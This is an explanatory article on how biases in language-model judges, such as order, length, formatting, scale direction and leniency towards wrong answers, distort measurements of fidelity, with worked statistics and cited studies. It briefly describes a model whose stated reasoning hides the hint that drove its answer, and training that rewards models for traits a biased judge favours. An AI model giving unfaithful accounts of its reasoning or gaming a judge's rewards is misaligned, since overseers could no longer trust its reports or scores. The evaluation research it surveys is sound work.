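# Biases in language-model judges and their effect on measuring fidelity

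## What a language-model judge does and what fidelity means

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another model. Language models are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot summarises documents correctly, or stays in character, could pay people to read thousands of responses, but that is slow and expensive. A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers but cannot tell whether a summary left out the main point. So the developer gives the responses to a second model, with instructions for grading them, and treats the grades as the measurement.

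Some of the errors in those grades are systematic. Judges favour texts with certain traits, such as length, whether or not those traits are relevant to the quality being graded, a tendency researchers call judge bias. This is a particular worry when judges grade fidelity, meaning how closely a text matches what it is supposed to match, because a text can be polished without being faithful, or the reverse.

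### From prompt to verdict

In practice a judge is mostly a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes templates for such prompts. The template for grading a single answer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and lists the qualities to weigh: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then asks for a short explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. The user's question and the answer fill two slots at the end. A script extracts the rating, which is the judge's verdict. The list of qualities is a very basic rubric; a fuller one explains what separates a 3 from a 4.

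In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response on its own. This takes one call per response and puts any number of systems on the same scale. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two good answers, and that absolute scores may shift if the judge model changes.

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two responses to the same question, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten systems make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, needs fewer comparisons because it compares every system with one fixed opponent. In the set-up that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes, a GPT-4 judge compares each model's output with one from a different version of GPT-4.

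In either format, the judge can also be given a reference, such as a model answer or a source document. This is called reference-based judging. A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why it helps. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could therefore solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

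Leaderboards average judges' verdicts to rank models. Developers also use verdicts as rewards during training and, at run time, to pick the best of several candidate responses before the user sees one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses. Judges also label responses as safe or unsafe. In medicine alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used a judge, on tasks from clinical notes to diagnostic reasoning. The same bias does different harm in each use, such as misranking a model on a leaderboard or, in training, rewarding a model for producing more of the favoured trait.

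### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The practice took its present form in 2023 with MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built to test whether a language model could replace human judges. Six models answered its 80 two-part questions, which covered eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4 judged the answers in pairs, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

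The finding that language-model judges agree with humans over 80% of the time, the same rate as between humans, became the standard justification for using them. The finding was real, but agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two models were, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Most comparisons that matter today are between close competitors. The human voters were also choosing the answer they preferred. Zheng and colleagues note that this single verdict combines accuracy with relevance and creativity, so a high agreement rate doesn't show how well the judge would measure any one of them.

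### Four things called fidelity

Factual accuracy is a match with the world. An answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia fails, however well it reads.

Faithfulness to a source means matching that particular document. If a hospital note lists two drugs and the summary lists three, the summary is unfaithful, even if the patient does take the third. If the note contains a mistake, a faithful summary repeats it.

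A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it matches what drove the model's answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a professor favours B, and the model answers B with a derivation that never mentions the remark. If the remark led the model to choose B, the derivation is unfaithful, even if B is correct and every step is valid. Reading the derivation can't show whether the remark had this effect, so someone has to run the question again without the remark.

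Persona fidelity is how closely a model matches an assigned character in personality and style as well as in facts. A model playing a curt, gloomy lighthouse keeper of 1850 fails if it replies with warm encouragement, even if everything it says about lamps is correct. If asked what causes cholera, it would be faithful to the persona by answering "bad air", even though that answer is factually wrong.

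A prompt that asks for "quality" leaves the judge to mix these in unknown proportions. Naming the right one is harder than it sounds. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models in which a judge looked for false statements. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that a model asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the truth, including reports of a teammate's error. The problem recurred when labels from three capable judges were scored the same way, because the fault was in the question. The mismatch was more common under one of the conditions being compared, so it biased the result.

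### Bias, noise and the number of items

Noise is error with no consistent direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times. The judges' own fluctuation accounted for 44.7% of the total variation in scores, so a single score of 9 against a single 8 is very weak evidence that one response is better.

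More data reduces noise. The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the value that unlimited data would give. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number, so using four times as many items halves the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this calculation for model evaluations.

Collecting more data does not reduce a judge's bias. If a model answers correctly 70% of the time, and the judge passes every correct answer and one in three wrong ones, the measured accuracy will be around 80%. With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%, which includes the true 70%. With 5,000 answers, it narrows to between 79% and 81%, which excludes the true value and makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

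Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this into a formula. When a single judge, drawn at random from a panel, scores one response to each of *n* questions, the variance of the average score is

(*S* + *G* + *R*) / *n* + *J*

where *S* is variation between questions, *G* is variation between a model's repeated attempts at the same question, *R* is leftover noise and *J* is variation in how generous the panel's judges are. Only the part in brackets shrinks as *n* grows. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench they estimated *S* = 0.634, *G* = 0.076, *R* = 0.564 and *J* = 0.339. With the benchmark's 80 questions the noise comes to 0.016 and the judge term to 0.339. Ten times as many questions would bring the total down from 0.355 to 0.341. The raw scores show the same thing: the answers of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 6.90 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 8.58 with Gemini 3 Flash, and each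 average carried a margin of 0.25 or less.

A judge that is equally harsh to everyone does no harm to a ranking. The trouble starts when its harshness depends on whose text it is grading. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, isolated that component in 350,000 judgements, using a coefficient that gives the share of variation in benchmark scores due to stable differences between systems. By convention 0.8 is good enough. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient levels off at

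*V* / (*V* + *W*)

where *V* is the variance between systems and *W* is the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. On MT-Bench questions that ceiling was 0.798 for a panel of six current judges, and 0.600 once Anand added three more, including an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. These figures are for pointwise scoring. When the judges compared pairs instead, in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though pairwise judging brings in an order effect of its own.

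Adding judges helps with *J* and *W* because biases in different directions partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues state that their method uses the panel's average as its standard, so the standard includes any shared bias, and detecting that bias requires information from outside the panel.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when run again, and valid if its verdict is correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory to judges, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as one of validity. Reliability is much easier to test, since it takes only a second run. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that this test can establish little, because a judge that always chose whichever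 response came first would get a perfect score.

A judge that is stable under harmless changes must also change its verdict when the right verdict changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that is only stable to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others were just as small but changed the claim's scope or certainty. For the second kind, human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. At settings where the judges were stable under rewording, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

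Some reliability statistics describe the test rather than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known in advance. A common coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how similarly the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The 0.52 was therefore a property of the test, not a measure of the judge's reliability. Measuring how often a judge is right requires correct labels to compare its marks against.

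For most open-ended text, those labels come from people, who don't apply a fixed standard. Feng and colleagues gave human raters the consistency checks they had designed for judges, and on complex tasks the raters were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs. Definitions also vary between papers. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that had judges rate "fluency" on the same set of summaries. Only one used the original human raters' definition, and that paper added a confusing reference to a speech disorder.

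### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to compare a judge with human labels is to count how often they match. The count misleads when one label is much more common than the other, because two raters who pass nearly everything will match often without discriminating at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 200 responses as pass or fail:

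| | Each passes half | Each passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 165 |
| Both fail | 85 | 5 |
| Only the person passes | 15 | 15 |
| Only the judge passes | 15 | 15 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the even case, chance agreement is the probability that the person and the judge both pass a response (0.5 × 0.5) plus the probability that both fail it (0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In the skewed case, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The low kappa is warranted because the judge caught only 5 of the 20 responses that the person failed. A judge that passed everything would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of zero.

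The correction can also be too severe. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a case with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. If most responses are good, two competent raters will both pass most of them, and kappa discounts this agreement as chance even though the raters are right. A kappa from a data set with few failures is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced set.

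The same correction for chance applies to the MT-Bench figures. Without ties there are two possible verdicts, so random guessing agrees half the time, and 85% agreement corrects to 0.70. With ties there are three, so random guessing agrees a third of the time, and 66% corrects to about 0.49. The human voters' agreement with one another, 63%, corrects to about 0.45.

Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. That requires two separate rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly wrong responses that it fails. If the person's labels in the skewed example are right, the judge's sensitivity is 92% and its specificity is 25%.

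## How order, length and formatting sway a verdict

To choose between two responses, a judge has to notice how they differ and then decide how much each difference matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the first step perception and the second prioritization, and measure them separately. An irrelevant trait can bias the verdict at either step. A judge may mistake a neatly bulleted answer for a more accurate one, or it may recognize that one answer is merely longer and reward the length anyway.

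### How a verdict forms

Cao and colleagues gathered 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sources. They had 21 judges pick the better response in each pair and, in separate calls, compare the two on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Asking about every attribute in both orders took 182.7 million calls. They then fitted a logistic model to each judge's choices:

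Pr(judge picks A) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here *d*₁ records which response the judge found to have more of the first attribute, *w*₁ is the weight that attribute carries in the judge's choices, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative totals give probabilities close to 1 or 0.

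Because of this function's shape, a modest bias does the most harm in close contests. Suppose a judge has a 55% probability of picking A, which corresponds to a total of 0.2. If reformatting B as a list lowers the total by 0.5, the probability of A drops to 43%, and the judge now favours B. If the judge had started at 95% for A, the same reformatting would have lowered the probability only to 92%.

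The judges largely agreed on how responses compared on individual attributes, even when they disagreed on which response was better. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated the first more insightful.

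These figures somewhat overstate how well the judges agree. They leave out two judges with severe position bias in their attribute answers (with all 21, the 85.9% becomes 83.6%). They also count a comparison only if both judges gave the same answers when the order changed, which removes many of the doubtful cases. Agreement was poor on some attributes that matter greatly for fidelity. Judges that picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed 89.2% of the time on "hallucination rate", which sounds much the same as factual accuracy, so the results may depend heavily on how the question is worded.

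Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.911 between two halves of the data, but they differed more from judge to judge, with an average correlation of 0.609 between two judges' weights. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Its predecessor, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Both are a problem for someone who wants to measure accuracy, though neither is an error if the aim is to predict what some group of users will like.

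Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with new ones learned from labelled examples, a procedure they call reweighting. Average agreement with the reference labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain comes from one data set, RM-Bench, where the pairs differ starkly in style, and without it the average gain is 3.99 points. For four judges, Cao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which retrains the model on the labels, and a rubric that named the six most heavily weighted attributes.

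| Agreement with reference labels (%) | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Rubric naming six attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| Reweighting the same six | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
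| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on every judge when there were few labels. With all the labels, fine-tuning won on three of the four judges, possibly because it can also change how the judge compares answers on each attribute. If a list leads the judge to overrate an answer's accuracy, reweighting can only increase or reduce the effect of that mistake on the verdict, not correct it.

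### Which response came first

Order is the easiest trait to test, because swapping two responses changes nothing about either of them. Norman and colleagues swapped responses for 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, as part of a larger audit of 118 runs and about 541,000 judgements. The audit used 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench labelled for objective correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Every judge used the same prompt template and ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The researchers switched off or minimised lengthy reasoning in models capable of it, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason at length before answering.

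They measure position bias as how far the first slot's share of wins departs from one half when each pair appears in both orders. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Neither the maker nor the release date predicts it well. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the much older GPT-4o scored 0.045.

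The flip rate, the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order, is easier to interpret. If every verdict names a winner, a departure of 0.192 requires at least 38% of verdicts to flip, yet Qwen 3 8B flipped only 18.9% on the same benchmark. Ties may explain the mismatch, since a tie is a win for neither slot. The flip rate also counts flips in opposite directions, which cancel out in a net figure. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of just 0.020 but flipped 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts, some towards the first slot and some towards the second. Part of that was ordinary inconsistency, because this judge was also one of the least repeatable.

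Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit. It scored 0.992 across repeated runs on a reliability coefficient where 1 is perfect, so random variation cannot explain its flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable, at 0.988, but had a flip rate of 12.2%. Repeating the runs would not have exposed either judge's bias. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend swapping the order, repeating each run at least three times and testing on two different kinds of benchmark before using a judge.

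Judges usually flipped more of their verdicts on harder items. GPT-4o-mini flipped 12.7% on MT-Bench and 38.0% on the harder JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%. This fits the logistic model, in which a small bias changes the verdict only when the judge is close to undecided. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on JudgeBench (about 2%) than on MT-Bench (under 4%), presumably because they could identify the correct answer.

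A judge's bias also depends on the criterion it is assessing. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measures bias separately for each criterion when judges compare two summaries. Informativeness had the highest bias rate in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Without a step in which the judge reflected on its verdict, DeepSeek V3.1 had a bias rate of 18.6% on informativeness and 10.9% on coherence. With that step, the rates were 24.3% and 0.2%. According to the paper, reflection makes a judge more willing to call two equally coherent summaries equal, so irrelevant features are less likely to decide the winner.

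It is less clear why order matters. One possible reason is that most language models process text from left to right, so they read the first response before the second. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once and can attend in both directions, should then be less affected. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that three such judges were more consistent than conventional ones when the order changed, but it did not test whether the direction of attention was the cause. Their average lead across nine biases was small, at 0.047. Without the weakest conventional judge, it fell to 0.008, with a confidence interval that included zero.

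### Raw agreement, kappa and ties

Norman and colleagues lead with the finding that raw agreement with human labels overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but roughly half of it seems to have a more mundane cause.

Their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that human voters called a tie. Their kappa appears to include those pairs, since they describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels and a chance agreement of about one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit this reading. It had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Correcting 84.9% for a one-in-three chance would give a kappa of 0.77, far above the reported one. A kappa of 0.511 implies an observed agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached on the same benchmark in 2023 with ties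 included. On that estimate, including ties lowers the score by about 17 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by about another 16.

RewardBench has only two labels, so its results show the effect of correcting for chance agreement alone. When two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the error rate, so a judge with 90% agreement has a kappa of 0.80. The average gap on RewardBench was about 10 points.

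A kappa of 0.4 to 0.5 on MT-Bench is better than it looks, because the human voters' agreement with one another is about 0.45 after correcting for chance. That leaves little room for a judge to score much higher, and all 21 judges fell between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge can match people's preferences about as well as any other and still be poor at recognising a correct answer.

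### Length and format

Researchers test for length bias in two ways, since they can't swap the lengths of two answers as they can swap their order. They either check whether the longer answer tends to win in pairs that already differ in length, or rewrite an answer to change its length and check whether the verdict changes. The two methods have produced results that seem incompatible.

For each judge, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias no longer needs to be treated as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics, but caution that they tried only one rubric. The correlations are oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.02 in either direction.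 If better answers also tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show a clearly positive correlation.

*Auditing the Judge*, by a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University, examines cases where people and the judge disagree, looking for traits of presentation that could explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where they agree, rewrites an answer to add one of those traits, and counts how often the judge changes its choice. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the November 2026 preprint drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public data sets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of choices on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, and jargon and narrative structure about 8% each. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices when an answer was rewritten as a list, and 36.6% in a separate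 test that changed an answer's length. A statistical adjustment that subtracts the estimated effect of each trait undid about 31.8% of the shifts.

GPT-4o was also among the 21 judges in the audit by Norman and colleagues, where its correlation between length and verdict was 0.003. Both results can be true, because a correlation across existing pairs reflects both the judge's bias and the quality of the answers. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 65 of 100 pairs, and the judge wrongly picks the longer answer in 15 of those 65 and correctly picks it in the other 35. It then picks the longer answer 50 times out of 100, and length appears to have no influence. How length relates to quality varies by data set. Cao and colleagues found that the response labelled as better tended to be the more verbose one in Nectar and the less verbose one in PPE Best-of-K.

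A reversal rate counts every changed verdict, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in a correlation. If lengthening an answer changes the verdict in its favour in 18 cases out of 100 and against it in another 18, the reversal rate is 36% but the average preference for length is zero. Something like this may be true of GPT-4o. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik put its net preference for longer answers at −0.04, close to zero, while Llama and two Gemini models clearly favoured length and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly favoured brevity. The two measures may also differ because deliberate rewrites change an answer's length by more than the typical difference between two existing answers.

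For measuring fidelity, the reversal rate is the more worrying number, because it bears on whether any single verdict would survive a change of presentation. But it can overstate bias, because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites that add either emoji and headings or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. If turning a paragraph into a comprehensive list adds two useful points, the judge may be right to change its verdict. Showing that it was wrong would require new human labels for the rewritten pair. Some verdicts would also change if the judge saw the same text again, and a fair measure has to subtract those.

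*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges preferred verbosity and an authoritative tone more strongly in pairwise than in pointwise judging. This seems to conflict with Anand's result that pairwise judging produces much more dependable rankings. Both could be right if judges agree with one another partly because they share the same superficial preferences, which would make the rankings dependable but still skewed.

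### Code, labels and the direction of a scale

Judges asked whether a program is correct are influenced by its variable names, even though the names make no difference to what the program does. Even slightly longer names make a judge more favourable, and the effect grows with the length of the name. Padding a program with meaningless material to make it look more complex can also lead a judge to accept incorrect code. Having the judge write test cases as part of its assessment does not eliminate these biases. They are forms of length bias, but are easier to interpret than length bias in prose, where a longer essay may contain more information.

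Labels can also bias a verdict. In most pairwise prompts, the first response is labeled "A", so swapping the responses changes each one's position and label together. A swap test therefore cannot show whether the judge prefers the first response or the letter. Exchanging only the letters while keeping the order fixed separates the two effects. In pointwise prompts, the labels attached to scores can cause a similar problem. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of bias in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, including the effects of the order in which a rubric lists its scores and of the symbols used for them.

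Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the numbers themselves. They took rubrics in which 5 means excellent and 1 means poor and reversed them, so that 1 meant excellent. The descriptions stayed the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a good summary 5 under the first rubric and 1 under the second. After converting the reversed scores back, they counted exact matches between the two. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, they also ran the normal rubric twice and computed

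deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries from the SummEval benchmark, its scores matched 90.1% of the time when it repeated the normal rubric but only 65.2% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 24.9 points. Comparing judges by the size of this drop can change which one looks better. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement between the normal and reversed scales, 80.8% and 81.9%. But Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time on the normal scale and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversing the scale lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

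Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found a positive deficit in 34 of the 35 combinations, exceeding 2 points in 30 of them. Larger models were not always better, as a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks. Reversing the scale also affected rankings, changing which system came first for two of the seven judges on one benchmark.

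Reversing the scale affected six of the seven judges least when they rated whether a summary's claims were supported by its source, and more when they rated softer criteria such as coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is harder to sway when it can check the response against something outside it, which would make ratings of faithfulness to a source more reliable. There are exceptions, however. GPT-5.4 was most affected when rating source support, and safety was among the most affected capabilities on another benchmark, even though it had fairly explicit rules.

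Scoring everything in both directions and averaging the results brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were small, usually 0.02 or less in rank correlation, and the procedure requires twice as many scoring runs. Averaging any two runs also removes some noise and breaks some ties, so the improvement may not come entirely from cancelling the bias.

### What has changed since 2023

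Position bias has shrunk the most. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges flipped between 25% and 50% of their verdicts when the order changed. In their own audit, judges flipped an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and the best judges flipped only 2% to 4%. Small, cheap judges, which developers tend to run on large volumes of text, still flip more than a third of their verdicts on hard items.

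Language-model judges used to favor longer answers uniformly, but now some favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones. A correction that assumes every judge favors longer answers would therefore make some judges worse. The reversals in *Auditing the Judge* suggest that judges remain sensitive to length even when they no longer have a net preference.

Formatting bias shows no comparable decline. Soumik found a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of Markdown, compared with at most 0.04 for position. Broader tests also suggest that biases persist. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used automatic edits to test for 12 biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tested for 12 and still found strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several. Much of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and the 39.4% figure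 comes from GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, so the size of the effect in the strongest judges of late 2026 is less certain. Scale direction has no 2023 baseline for comparison. GPT-5.4 was much less affected than GPT-4o-mini on most benchmarks, but Gemma-4-31B, also a 2026 model, had some of the largest deficits.

Some of the old names for biases no longer describe what judges do. "Authority bias" originally meant favoring answers with references, including invented ones. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, when adding a fabricated citation to an answer changed a judge's verdict, the change went against that answer 89% of the time. For an emotional rewrite, the figure was 97%. These two edits swayed judges most, well ahead of position. An invented citation is a real defect, so a judge may be right to mark an answer down for it. Emotional tone has no bearing on whether an answer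 is true, but it would matter in a response that is supposed to stay in character.

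## Leniency towards wrong answers and its effect on measured accuracy

When a judge marks single responses as correct or incorrect, the share it passes becomes the model's reported accuracy. The main danger is that the judge passes wrong answers, and as the kappa example showed, high raw agreement with people can conceal this. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the researchers labelled 105 responses from recent models as faithful descriptions or not, and their judge agreed with them on 102, or 97%. But the judge had passed all 105, including the only three that the researchers had labelled inaccurate. Three inaccurate responses are too few to estimate how often the judge passes wrong answers.

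### The pass-rate equation

Let *q*₁ be a judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and *q*₀ its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). Suppose a model's true accuracy is *θ*. Correct answers that pass make up *θq*₁ of the total. The judge also passes a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀). The measured pass rate is the sum:

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

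A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 93% scores 0.93 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.75, or about 0.945, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 0.897. The first score is about 1.5 points too high and the second about 20, so the measured gap between the models is under 5 points instead of 23.

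Collecting the terms in *θ* shows why:

*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *Jθ*, where *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1

The first term is the score that a model that is always wrong would get, which is 75% with this judge. *J* is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing that is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. The measured difference between two models is their true difference multiplied by *J*. Here *J* is 0.21, so a 23-point gap shrinks to 4.8 points. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance, and detecting it takes about 12 times as many responses from each model as it would with a perfect judge.

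A lenient judge can still understate the accuracy of a model that is rarely wrong. A model that was right 99% of the time would score 95.8%, because the judge would reject 4% of its correct answers and have few wrong ones to accept.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by *J*, or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks them identically. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were safety violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most responses are harmless, but the first has higher *J*, 0.61 to 0.49. *J* measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the judge's results, but not how noisy those results are. The first judge raises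 almost twice as many false alarms, which makes its violation rate noisier. On these numbers, the two judges would need about the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The error rates in the example are realistic for at least one task. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid. The invalid feedback included wrong suggestions and comments on code the student had not written.

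Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy barely reflects how often a judge accepts invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. With that mix, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% is right 91% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is right only 82% of the time. Yet Gemini's *J* is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the other judge, so it would preserve nearly twice as much of the gap between two models.

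The largest error by any single judge was too strict rather than too lenient. That judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, 17.6 points below the experts' 92.8%.

Jain and colleagues first combined the judges by majority vote, counting feedback as valid if at least 8 of the 14 passed it. This rule had a specificity of only 19.2%. It was also vulnerable to missing or malformed verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total. Its largest error across the six labelled models was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of those verdicts. A minority veto, which fails feedback if at least four judges reject it, worked better. Specificity rose to 30.9%, sensitivity was 95.5%, and the largest error fell to 2.8 points.

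That result depends partly on the test set. The veto still passed 69% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close to the true rate because about 94% of the feedback was valid, and at that level the wrong passes roughly cancel the wrong rejections. With the same error rates, a model whose feedback was valid only 70% of the time would score about 88%. All 14 judges also accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have rejected those.

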